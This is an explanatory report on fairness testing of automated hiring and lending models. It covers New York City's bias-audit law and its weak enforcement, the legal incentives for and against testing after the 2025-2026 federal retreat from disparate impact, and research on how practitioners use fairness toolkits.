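In the second half of 2023, Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors and others who sold related services. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always "pretty awful". Auditors would get more business from a stricter law, which may have influenced their views, but they also described specific problems that don't depend on opinion.

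The law makes employers responsible, but vendors often hold the data. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors to get it, and others said that non-disclosure agreements were an obstacle. Some employers had no demographic data either. One didn't know its applicants' sex, so it assumed that half were women because about half the national population is. That assumption can't be used to work out how many women the tool selected. Some auditors guessed race and sex from names, although the rules forbid it.

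Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. One auditor said that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick applicants' records that would give "stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an audit can leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, if it discloses the choice. The rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence, and they let employers pool their data with that of a vendor's other customers.

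The employer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Better software won't solve these problems. Eticas, an auditing firm, built a program to automate the tests the law requires, but *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) still lists data requirements and reliability among the difficulties.

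The audits did some good. A few clients gave auditors full access to their data after the first results showed a problem. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, from denying the results to accepting them. But the law didn't require clients to act on the results.

### How the city checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement during the law's first two years. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

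DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP made little use of its investigation workbook or of the help available from the city's technology office.

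The 17 are only potential violations, and Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect tougher enforcement. But the review may also understate the problem, because all 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. These companies had at least tried to comply, and DCWP did not check any that had published nothing.

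The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach DCWP. The city advised one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers obey the law, because applicants seldom know that an employer has used a covered tool, and most of those who tried to complain by phone might not have got through.

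DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the technology office and examine audits more closely. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and DCWP cited limited resources, which suggests that a lack of legal power was not the main obstacle.

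DCWP has become more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. However, most of the initiatives it describes concern consumer issues such as junk fees and subscriptions.

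In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. Employers now have more reason to expect an investigation, but a study and a larger budget won't change much unless DCWP looks for missing audits.

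### When publishing nothing is cheaper

An employer that already has its audit results can compare two risks. If it publishes, rejected applicants may use the results in a lawsuit. If it doesn't, DCWP may fine it. Publishing nothing costs less, on average, if:

q × F < r × L

Here q is the chance that DCWP catches the employer in a given year, F is the fine, r is how much publishing raises the chance of a lawsuit, and L is the cost of that lawsuit.

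Wright and colleagues put the largest fine for a year at $547,500, or $1,500 a day. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of being caught is 2%, which makes the expected fine $10,950, and a lawsuit would cost $1 million.

| Impact ratio in the audit | Increase in chance of a lawsuit | Expected cost of publishing | Expected fine for not publishing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
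| 0.95 | 0.2 percentage points | $2,000 | $10,950 | Publish |
| 0.70 | 3 percentage points | $30,000 | $10,950 | Publish nothing |

Employers that follow this reasoning publish good results and withhold bad ones, which fits what the auditors described. For the employer with a ratio of 0.70, publishing would cost less than withholding only if the chance of being caught rose above about 5.5%.

An employer that has not yet ordered an audit must also pay for one. If the audit costs $20,000, that alone is more than the expected fine, so the employer saves money by not testing its tool for bias. It also avoids creating evidence that a court might later order it to hand over.

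The numbers could easily be different because the law doesn't make clear whether the daily fine applies to each tool, job advert or applicant. A fine for every applicant could be enormous. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's largest annual fine, but one case they cite, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000. Some employers also obey laws without calculating the cost of breaking them, and a good audit result can help a company's reputation.

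The city could give employers more reason to comply by searching for missing audits, which raises q, or by raising fines. It could also require employers to send every audit to a public repository and define covered tools by what they do, as Wright and colleagues recommend. DCWP could then more easily see who had not filed an audit, and employers would find it harder to claim an exemption. Protecting employers from lawsuits over what they publish would also encourage compliance, but it would take useful evidence away from applicants who had suffered discrimination.

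### How far the comparison with lending goes

Lenders routinely test their models, and inspection probably explains a good deal of the difference between them and New York employers. But lenders also have more experience with statistical models than most employers. They show their results to examiners in confidence, while employers in New York must publish theirs where anyone thinking of suing can read them. Local Law 144 was also only about four months old when the Cornell students did their search.

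Researchers learned about lenders' tests by interviewing the people who run them, but looked for employers' audits on public websites. A similar search of banks' websites would probably have found very few fairness tests, and some New York employers may be testing their tools without disclosing it.

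## Can the law discourage testing, and what happens when enforcement is withdrawn?

A company takes a legal risk when it tests for fairness, because someone suing it may later use the results. The risk is greatest if it tests voluntarily, finds a disparity and does not change the model. Disparate impact liability gave many US lenders their main reason to test, but federal agencies have retreated from enforcing it since April 2025. Two firms that sell fairness tests told a court in May 2026 that clients had cut back on testing, but they gave no figures.

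### When a test becomes evidence

Suppose the employer in the earlier example measures an impact ratio of 0.70, learns that another model would raise it to 0.76 with almost no loss of accuracy, and keeps the original anyway. If a rejected applicant sues, the employer's files help prove both the disparity and the refusal of an equally effective alternative. If the employer had never tested, the applicant's lawyers would have to get the hiring records and pay a statistician, and would have no memo proving that managers knew.

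One lawyer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Under a mandate, a lender can also get into trouble for having no test results, because its examiners expect them. A company that tests voluntarily creates the same evidence as one that is required to test, but gets no credit from a regulator.

Lawyers can reduce the legal risk of testing by restricting who sees the results and by ordering the test themselves, so that attorney-client privilege may cover it. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, such as who applied and whom the employer chose, so an opponent can still calculate the impact ratio. Secrecy also makes problems harder to fix, as at lenders whose model builders can't see the test results.

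The main argument against staying ignorant is that an employer can be liable for a gap it never measured. The employer may first learn of the gap from the opposing side's expert in a lawsuit, after the model has rejected thousands more people.

Whether testing is safer than not testing depends largely on what the company would do with a bad result. In an invented example, a company's model has a 30% chance of a serious gap. A test that would certainly find the gap costs $20,000, and a repair that removes the risk costs another $20,000. A lawsuit over the gap costs $2 million, or $3 million if the company knew about it. Knowing also doubles the chance of a lawsuit, because someone may leak the result.

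| Expected cost to the company | If an unknown gap has a 5% chance of leading to a lawsuit | If the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Test and repair any gap | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Test and leave any gap | $110,000 | $38,000 |

At 5%, testing and repairing is slightly cheaper than not testing, while testing and doing nothing is by far the worst choice. A lawyer who doubts that managers will pay for a repair therefore has a reason to advise against testing, particularly at companies whose fairness teams can only give advice. At 1%, not testing is the cheapest choice even for a company that would repair the gap, so weaker enforcement can discourage testing without making it riskier.

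### The risk in closing a gap

A company that does act on its test results may face a discrimination claim from people disadvantaged by the change. In its June 2026 opinion on job discrimination, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that even a neutral-looking change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that switches to a fairer model because of its effect on racial balance discriminates against the people who lose out.

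The opinion relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's discarded promotion exam. But the firefighters had already taken that exam, and some had earned promotions they then did not get. In the same decision, the Supreme Court said the law does not stop an employer from considering how to design a test that is fair to people of every race before giving it. This suggests that an employer takes less legal risk if it compares models before any of them has scored a real applicant.

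The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability puts a "racial thumb on the scales", relying on a passage from a separate opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The majority did not decide whether such liability is constitutional. A cautious lawyer may still worry, because the federal government now holds Scalia's view and could use it against an employer. Such a lawyer would find a fairness test less useful, since the company may not feel free to fix what it finds.

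### Collecting demographic data

Legal worries can also prevent testing by discouraging companies from collecting the data they need for it. According to *The Fair Lending Model*, US credit law explicitly requires lenders to test for discrimination if they collect demographic data. The researchers think this may be one reason lenders are nervous about asking borrowers for it. Such a rule can end up discouraging testing, because a lender can avoid the duty by not collecting the data. Many lenders estimate race from names and addresses instead. That works less well for other traits, and one participant called data on disability "much, much more difficult" to collect.

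Privacy law is another obstacle to testing, especially in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations use special categories of data, including race, religion, health and sexual orientation, only under specified exceptions. Sex and age are not among them, so a European company can more easily compare men with women than one ethnic group with another.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, tried to ease this problem for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. It lets providers use special categories of data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, would not be adequate. Providers must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This exception means that privacy law does not always forbid such tests, but a company still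 has to persuade people to reveal this information, and a data breach would expose it.

Large American employers have had a different reason to hold some of this data, because they must report the race and sex of their workforce to the federal government each year on a form called the EEO-1. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end this requirement, along with similar reports from unions, schools and state and local governments. The EEO-1 covers employees and not applicants, so ending it would not directly remove the data needed to test a hiring model. The change could matter more for models that recommend promotions. Some employers might also stop asking for race and sex altogether if they no longer had a report to file, though many would continue for their own purposes.

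### Laws that give credit for testing

A legislature can make testing less risky by letting a company use its tests in its own defence. Connecticut's SB5, a law that takes effect in October 2027, does this. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that under SB5, courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. The law doesn't require bias audits, unlike New York City's law. An employer can't defend itself merely by saying that software made the decision.

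California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, take a similar approach. They make both anti-bias testing and its absence relevant to a discrimination claim. A court can look at how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and how the employer responded. This is sensible because an employer gets little credit for a careless test or for a good one that it ignored. In terms of the table above, the rules make not testing more expensive and make testing and repairing cheaper.

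Neither state offers full protection. A court that is allowed to consider an employer's testing can also find it inadequate, so the employer can't know beforehand how much testing will help. A legislature could create a much stronger incentive by giving complete immunity to any company that tests. But this would also protect companies that tested superficially, and would leave people with no remedy if a well-tested model still discriminated against them.

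Illinois relies more on liability. Since January 2026, an employer there breaks the law if its use of AI in employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also can't use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The law doesn't require employers to test, but they would struggle to know what effect their software has without testing it. The Washington Legal Foundation's article advises employers to test for disparate impact even where no audit is required, and to document what they do about the results.

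Lawsuits may also give software vendors a reason to test. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday over rejections from more than 100 jobs, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denied this and argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as its customers' agent. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

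The agency theory could greatly affect whether vendors test, because a vendor that applicants might sue directly can't leave the problem to its customers. Its liability could also be large, since one model may have scored applicants for thousands of employers. But the same risk may make its lawyers more anxious about what an internal test would reveal.

### The federal retreat

Federal policy has moved the other way. In an April 2025 memo, the CFPB told staff that it would not carry out examinations or enforcement for bias "based solely on statistical evidence". *The Fair Lending Model* describes this as essentially the end of reviews for disparate impact. That seems right, because examiners usually detect disparate impact by comparing outcomes between groups, and a lender with no intention to discriminate is unlikely to have left any other evidence. Examiners have broad discretion over what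 they look for, which made fair lending supervision powerful but also let the agency make this change easily, without a new law or regulation.

Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order whose stated goal was to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the order told the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases a low priority. The EEOC then decided to stop its disparate-impact investigations. Kalpana Kotagal, its only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, later criticised the agency's enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal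 Trade Commission, which enforces credit law against some lenders, has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The CFPB went further in April 2026 with a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, the regulation had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The new version, in effect since 21 July, states that the Act contains no such test. A neutral-looking criterion now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people based on that trait.

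Under the new rule, a lender still has good reason to review a model's inputs for proxies, since deliberately using a proxy remains illegal. But the rule gives it no reason to compare approval rates between groups or search for a less discriminatory algorithm. A lender that kept only the review of inputs would miss the gaps between groups that the later steps were meant to find.

### What the statutes may still require

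An agency can change its regulation and its priorities, but not a statute. The table shows how the legal position differs by type of decision.

| Decision | What federal agencies have done | What can still create liability for disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | The housing department proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015, and state laws |
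| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | The CFPB removed the effects test from its regulation | State laws, and possibly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself |
| Hiring and promotion | The EEOC stopped its investigations and plans to rescind its guidelines | Title VII, which has mentioned disparate impact explicitly since 1991, and state laws |

Mortgage lenders therefore have the strongest legal reason to keep testing. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the CFPB's change will matter most for loans that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover, such as credit cards, car finance and personal loans. The housing department's proposal, which the National Consumer Law Center's *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) addresses, concerns the department's own rules and could not by itself undo the Supreme Court's reading of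 the Act.

The law on other loans is less certain. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that it doesn't. Its argument is based on the wording of the statutes. The Court has found disparate-impact liability in laws that, besides banning discrimination, forbid actions that "otherwise adversely affect" employees or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, phrases that refer to consequences. The credit statute only forbids a lender to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" a protected trait or because of one, which the opinion takes to require intent.

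The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 27 May, asks a federal court to strike down the CFPB's rule. The Alliance, another non-profit and two testing companies argue that Congress modelled the credit law on *Griggs*, the case that recognised disparate impact in employment, and that bills to limit the law to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. *The Fair Lending Model* states that courts have consistently found that the law covers disparate impact. The Justice Department attributes that view to only "some lower courts" and criticises them for relying on the law's history instead of its text.

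The Justice Department's position has shifted. In 2018, during Trump's first term, its Office of Legal Counsel informally advised the CFPB that it was reasonable to read the Act as covering disparate impact. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges must now decide which reading is best. The textual argument against this reading is serious, and the current Court gives great weight to text, so lenders can't count on the older interpretation surviving, though they can't safely assume that it no longer applies.

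The courts could take years to settle the question. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court. Borrowers generally have five years to sue under the Act, so a court could eventually judge a lender's current model by a standard that the CFPB has rejected.

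The statute is much clearer on employment. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, stresses that the Justice Department's opinion on Title VII is not binding and can't protect employers from liability. Employers will probably use the opinion's arguments to defend themselves in court.

If courts accepted those arguments, employers would have much less reason to test. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that hiring tests are related to the job, and would require an employer to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. An employer could probably defend almost any hiring model that way without studying whether its scores predict performance. The person suing would also need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative, which is hard to get without access to the model.

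The EEOC plans to rescind its 1978 guidelines, which would remove another prompt to test, since the guidelines tell employers how to justify a procedure that fails the four-fifths rule. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review. The EEOC has said rescinding its version would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

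Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that existing civil rights law remains one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for these systems. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying that law to AI. Now that the agency's investigations have stopped, accountability depends more on lawsuits by applicants, who seldom have the evidence to win.

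State regulators may replace some of the lost pressure. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules on lending discrimination, and calls the result a "compliance minefield" for banks. A bank that lends nationally may find it easier to test one model for every state than to maintain separate versions, but a lender that operates only in states without such rules lacks this reason to keep testing.

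### Are companies testing less?

The most direct evidence comes from the two companies suing the CFPB. BLDS does statistical analysis for lenders, and SolasAI sells software that checks lenders' models for disparities and suggests alternatives. Both companies allege that clients have reduced spending on their services because of the new rule. SolasAI also alleges that potential clients paused contract negotiations before the rule came out, and that it had to delay raising money from investors.

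Both companies have an interest in this account because they sell tests and must show that the rule harmed them before a court will hear their case. Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) describes their lost business as a stronger basis for suing than the non-profits' claims. The complaint doesn't name the clients or give the size of the cuts. It was also filed almost two months before the rule took effect, so it can't show what lenders did afterwards.

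Even if the allegations are accurate, a bank could spend less on consultants and still test. It might bring the work in-house, buy cheaper software, or run fewer alternative models while continuing to compare approval rates. It might also have cut its budget for unrelated reasons. But the allegations are consistent with what people in the industry told researchers before the rule changed, which was that lenders test because they fear regulators.

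Lenders could save a meaningful amount by stopping fairness testing. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a statement that one regulator's decision to read disparate impact into a single law can raise a company's compliance costs by more than $1 million a year. That figure also comes from a lawsuit, brought by business groups against the CFPB, so it deserves similar caution. A large bank can afford $1 million a year and may think it worth paying in case a future administration resumes enforcement. For a small online lender that makes only personal loans, the same sum could determine whether it has a fair lending team.

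The new rule may raise some costs. Mayer Brown notes the plaintiffs' complaint that lenders will need one set of compliance rules for mortgages and another for everything else. A bank that offers both could avoid the duplication by continuing to test all its models, or by keeping full tests for mortgages and dropping them for credit cards. The second choice would leave the bank's fair lending team and procedures in place, so the change would not show up in a survey that covered only whether lenders had such a team.

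## Why have fairness toolkits not settled the matter?

Fairness toolkits automate the calculations in a fairness test, which are seldom the hard part. A team still needs suitable data and a sensible choice of groups and measures before using a toolkit, and must then work out what the result means in law and in daily use. In studies of toolkit use, some practitioners changed the problem to suit the software, and others approved a model because of measures they hadn't thought about.

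### What a toolkit needs from its user

The *Common fairness metrics* page of Fairlearn's user guide gives an example with three lists, which record the true outcome (0 or 1), the model's prediction (0 or 1) and the group (a, b or c) for each of 18 people. A few lines of code are enough to find that the model selected 75% of group a and 50% of groups b and c, an impact ratio of 0.67.

Many workplaces don't have all the data a fairness toolkit needs. Hiring software vendors and lenders often don't know which demographic groups applicants belong to, and employers don't know how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

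Fairness toolkits usually require yes-or-no predictions. That suits a model that accepts or rejects applicants, but not a music service that ranks thousands of songs or a chatbot that writes replies. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues reports that people who build chatbots want to assess whole conversations, which standard fairness software largely can't do.

Whoever runs the test also has to see all three lists together. Model builders at many lenders can't do this, and neither can many vendors of hiring software.

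Finally, somebody must choose a fairness measure before a toolkit can help. At the fraud detection vendor, anti-fraud staff and the business side preferred different measures. AI Fairness 360 could have calculated the measures each side preferred, but the two sides would still have disagreed.

### Eleven practitioners and a school dataset

In 2022, Deng and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to build a tutoring model. The practitioners had all met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. They built their models in advance, from data on about 650 pupils. In an hour-long interview, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, picked one and applied it to their model while thinking aloud.

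Seven participants had started with regression, which predicts a number such as a pupil's final grade. Both toolkits had better support for classification, which sorts people into categories such as "needs tutoring" and "doesn't", and five of the seven switched to it. One did so to follow an example on Fairlearn's website. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to fit the software.

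The switch could affect which pupils get help. If a school has ten tutoring places and the model puts 40 pupils in the "needs tutoring" category, the category alone doesn't show which ten need it most. Predicted grades would at least give teachers an initial ranking.

The seven participants who dropped or ignored traits such as sex didn't consider whether other columns might reveal the same information. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* warns against this mistake, but people in a hurry may not read it.

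Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to think through what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive trait would imply. Programmers often copy examples, but a measure that suits an example loan model may be wrong for a model that allocates tutoring.

The study may exaggerate these habits, because participants had little time and no colleagues to consult. Several wanted to speak to education or legal experts, which they might have done at work. But when the researchers asked about time pressure, participants said they would look for a quick solution in their jobs too.

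### Help and hindrance

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) compared 20 practitioners who had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 with ten who were new to toolkits. In interviews, everyone described how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a similar task about patients' use of medical services.

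Before the tutorial, the newcomers didn't think about fairness unprompted. Afterwards they discussed whether their models' results might be unfair, how to reduce the problem, and how much accuracy to give up. One newcomer could imagine running a quick check at work and finding something unexpected. Experienced users said that toolkits saved them time and helped them explain fairness to business colleagues who couldn't code.

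However, 12 of the 30 used the toolkits uncritically. They calculated every available measure without asking what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory because measures they had often picked arbitrarily reached certain values.

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 |

Experience seems to help, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

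How people had learned about fairness may matter more than how long they had worked on it. All ten participants who had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines judged measures by whether they suited the problem. Half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every measure instead. People who seek out such discussions may already be more careful, so this doesn't prove that the discussions made the difference.

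It is also hard to say how much the toolkit changed the newcomers' thinking. The researchers had no comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial, and they asked everyone about possible harms. One newcomer said the conversation had changed their view more than the software had.

More experienced participants worried about misuse. One said that fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies, and that people sometimes ticked it without question. A toolkit makes that easier, because its output looks like evidence of a careful test even if nobody thought about which measure to use.

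### Who is supposed to do the work?

Toolkits are also written mainly for people who have little control over deadlines or releases. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 toolkits for AI ethics, 16 of them from technology companies. This broader group included code, checklists, worksheets and cards for group discussion. The researchers read each toolkit's materials to identify its intended users, what they were supposed to do, and how that was supposed to change a product.

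Most toolkits presented ethics as technical work for individual data scientists and engineers, even when they called fairness both a social and a technical problem. Many advised users to involve the people affected by a system, but gave little guidance on how to find them or what to do if they disagreed with the company.

The toolkits' designers often expected change to come from a thoughtful employee or a good discussion within a team. For example, a set of cards from the design firm IDEO recommended that anyone on a team should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" over a worrying feature. An employee may need more support than a card provides to do that a week before launch. Only one of the 27 toolkits included resources for workers who wanted to organise and gain more power over such decisions.

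Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' materials, not how companies used them, so a team might well add the missing steps itself. They also collected the toolkits in 2021, and some have probably changed since. But their criticism fits what practitioners say about their jobs. Participants in Balayn's study could point out harms, but whoever had requested the model made the final decision on whether to use it.

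A few toolkits were designed for people outside the company. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit gave community groups questions to ask officials and vendors about automated systems. Such a tool might help create demand for fairness testing, whereas Fairlearn is useful only after someone has decided to test.

### What is available in 2026

Many research tools are hard even to install. Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024), in *From Literature to Practice*, tried 41 fairness testing tools from the academic literature. They allowed two hours for each, as a professional tester might when choosing software for a project, and only five passed. The rest failed because of outdated programming languages, conflicts with other software, broken links or poor instructions.

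Of the five, only Scikit-fairness still received regular updates, and the other four had received none since the research behind them ended. None of the five had a user interface designed for professional testers. Most worked only with yes-or-no data, and one of them could examine only a single sensitive trait at a time. The full list of 41 tools was also narrow, with 26 for models that sort table rows into categories and only one specifically for regression.

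The review is more informative about research prototypes than about the toolkits a company would probably choose. AI Fairness 360 was on the list but not among the five tools that passed, although the reviewers installed it as a component of another tool. Fairlearn is not listed by name.

The main toolkits are better maintained. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python software, dates version 0.14.0 of Fairlearn to June 2026. According to Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, the changes were mostly small, such as support for newer versions of Python, a bug fix and clearer documentation. Fairlearn's user guide covers custom measures, charts, confidence intervals, overlapping groups such as older women, and four kinds of method for reducing disparities. Confidence intervals are particularly useful because they can stop a team from treating an inconclusive result as a pass.

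Some toolkits now assess more than tables of data. Oracle's *Release Notes* (2025) for its Guardian AI toolkit describe new measures of whether a language model writes more toxic text about one group than another. An earlier update was designed to avoid "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making results worse for some groups. But toxicity is only one kind of unfairness, and the 2026 review found that practitioners still struggled to define a fair output for generative AI.

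According to the same review, practitioners have used toolkits much more since 2023, and many praise them for making the work easier to start. But interviews from 2021 to 2025 repeatedly found that some people who wanted to use toolkits didn't understand how the fairness measures differed. More than 100 of the 161 studies also found that tools, policies or guidelines for responsible AI were too general for practitioners' work. Nineteen studies proposed more specific ones, often designed with the people who would use them.

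### Why a ratio can't settle a legal question

One respondent to the 2022 survey by Deng and colleagues complained that most toolkit techniques neglect the "regulatory landscape, and real-world deployment". The four-fifths rule illustrates the regulatory part of this complaint.

Some software treats the four-fifths ratio as if it were the law. Fiddler, which sells model-monitoring software, defines disparate impact in its documentation as one group's pass rate divided by another's. It says the result must be above 80% and calls this "the only legal metric available". Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists mistook one part of discrimination law for the whole. The mistake is common enough that Fairlearn's user guide warns against it.

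Raghavan and Kim (2024) point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They call it a crude test that often flags practices that don't need a closer look and misses others that do. In their example, selection rates of 67% for Black applicants and 90% for white applicants give a ratio of 0.74.

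Suppose those rates come from an employer that uses a model to score applicants for electrician jobs on their knowledge of electrical safety. The employer can show that people with low scores cause more accidents, and nobody has found an equally good test with a smaller gap. Another employer, hiring thousands of office workers, selects 75% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Its model favours people who live near the office, although distance is unrelated to how well they work. Ignoring distance would almost close the gap.

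Code that applies a threshold of 0.80 would fail the electricians' model and pass the office workers' model. A court could easily reach the opposite result, because the electricians' employer can justify its model, whereas the office workers' employer cannot and has ignored a better alternative. Neither the justification nor the alternative appears in the three lists that a toolkit needs.

Toolkits can still help with part of a legal analysis by letting a team compare several models and find out whether a fairer one predicts equally well. But a toolkit can't establish that a safety test is relevant to an electrician's job, because that requires evidence about the work and probably a lawyer.

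A toolkit's remedy can also create a new legal problem. Some mitigation methods set a different cut-off score for each group, which can bring the impact ratio to 0.80 or above. Balayn and colleagues note that treating groups differently in this way can be direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment. A data scientist who sees only the improved ratio may think the problem is solved.

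The law also differs between countries and changes over time. In the European Union, a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) describes this test as closer to an open-ended standard than to a clear rule, so no fixed ratio could settle a case. In the United States, the guideline behind the 0.80 threshold could soon be withdrawn, and a company that built the threshold into its software would then be testing against a guideline no longer in force.

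### What can change after the test

A model can pass a sound fairness test and still lead to unequal treatment in use. For example, a hospital might use a model to identify patients likely to be readmitted, so that nurses can phone them. In testing, the model might find 80% of such patients in each of two groups.

The hospital then loses some nurses and raises the cut-off score to shorten the list. More patients in group B had scores just above the old cut-off, so more of them drop off the list. The remaining nurses reach 90% of listed patients in group A but only 70% in group B, where more people need an interpreter. Later, a new clinic joins the hospital. Half of the group B patients who are likely to be readmitted now come from this clinic, and the model finds only 30% of them because their medical records contain little information.

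| Patients likely to be readmitted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| On the list in testing | 80% | 80% |
| On the list after the cut-off rises | 60% | 50% |
| Reached by a nurse | 54% | 35% |
| Reached by a nurse after the new clinic joins | 54% | 28% |

Patients in group A are now almost twice as likely to get a call, although nobody has changed the model since it passed the fairness test. A new version of the toolkit wouldn't reveal this unless somebody reran the test on new data.

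The main obstacles to doing so lie outside the software. The hospital could put "reached by a nurse" in place of the model's prediction and use the same toolkit to compare the groups. But it would have to record the calls, find out which patients were readmitted, and make somebody responsible for repeating the test. It would also have to account for readmissions that the calls prevented.

Without a reminder, practitioners may not consider that the people a model serves might come to differ from those in its data. Only a fifth of the participants in Balayn's study mentioned this, though it is a well-known technical problem. A toolkit could include a checklist with questions about who sets the cut-off and who can overrule the model, but a manager would often have to answer them.

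### Would better tools lead to more testing?

One view is that better toolkits would increase testing by reducing the work involved and making the results easier to understand. Some evidence supports this. Voria and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that those who expected a toolkit to be useful were the most likely to intend to use one. Ten of the 11 participants in the school study said a toolkit had to fit their existing way of working, and eight liked Fairlearn's resemblance to scikit-learn, a popular package they already used for building models.

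Readable results could also persuade managers. Several participants in that study liked a dashboard that Fairlearn offered at the time, and one thought it would be more helpful to the business than a page of code. Fairlearn's developers have since stopped developing the dashboard. A cheap first test could also create demand, because some leaders want proof of unfairness before they pay for a proper investigation.

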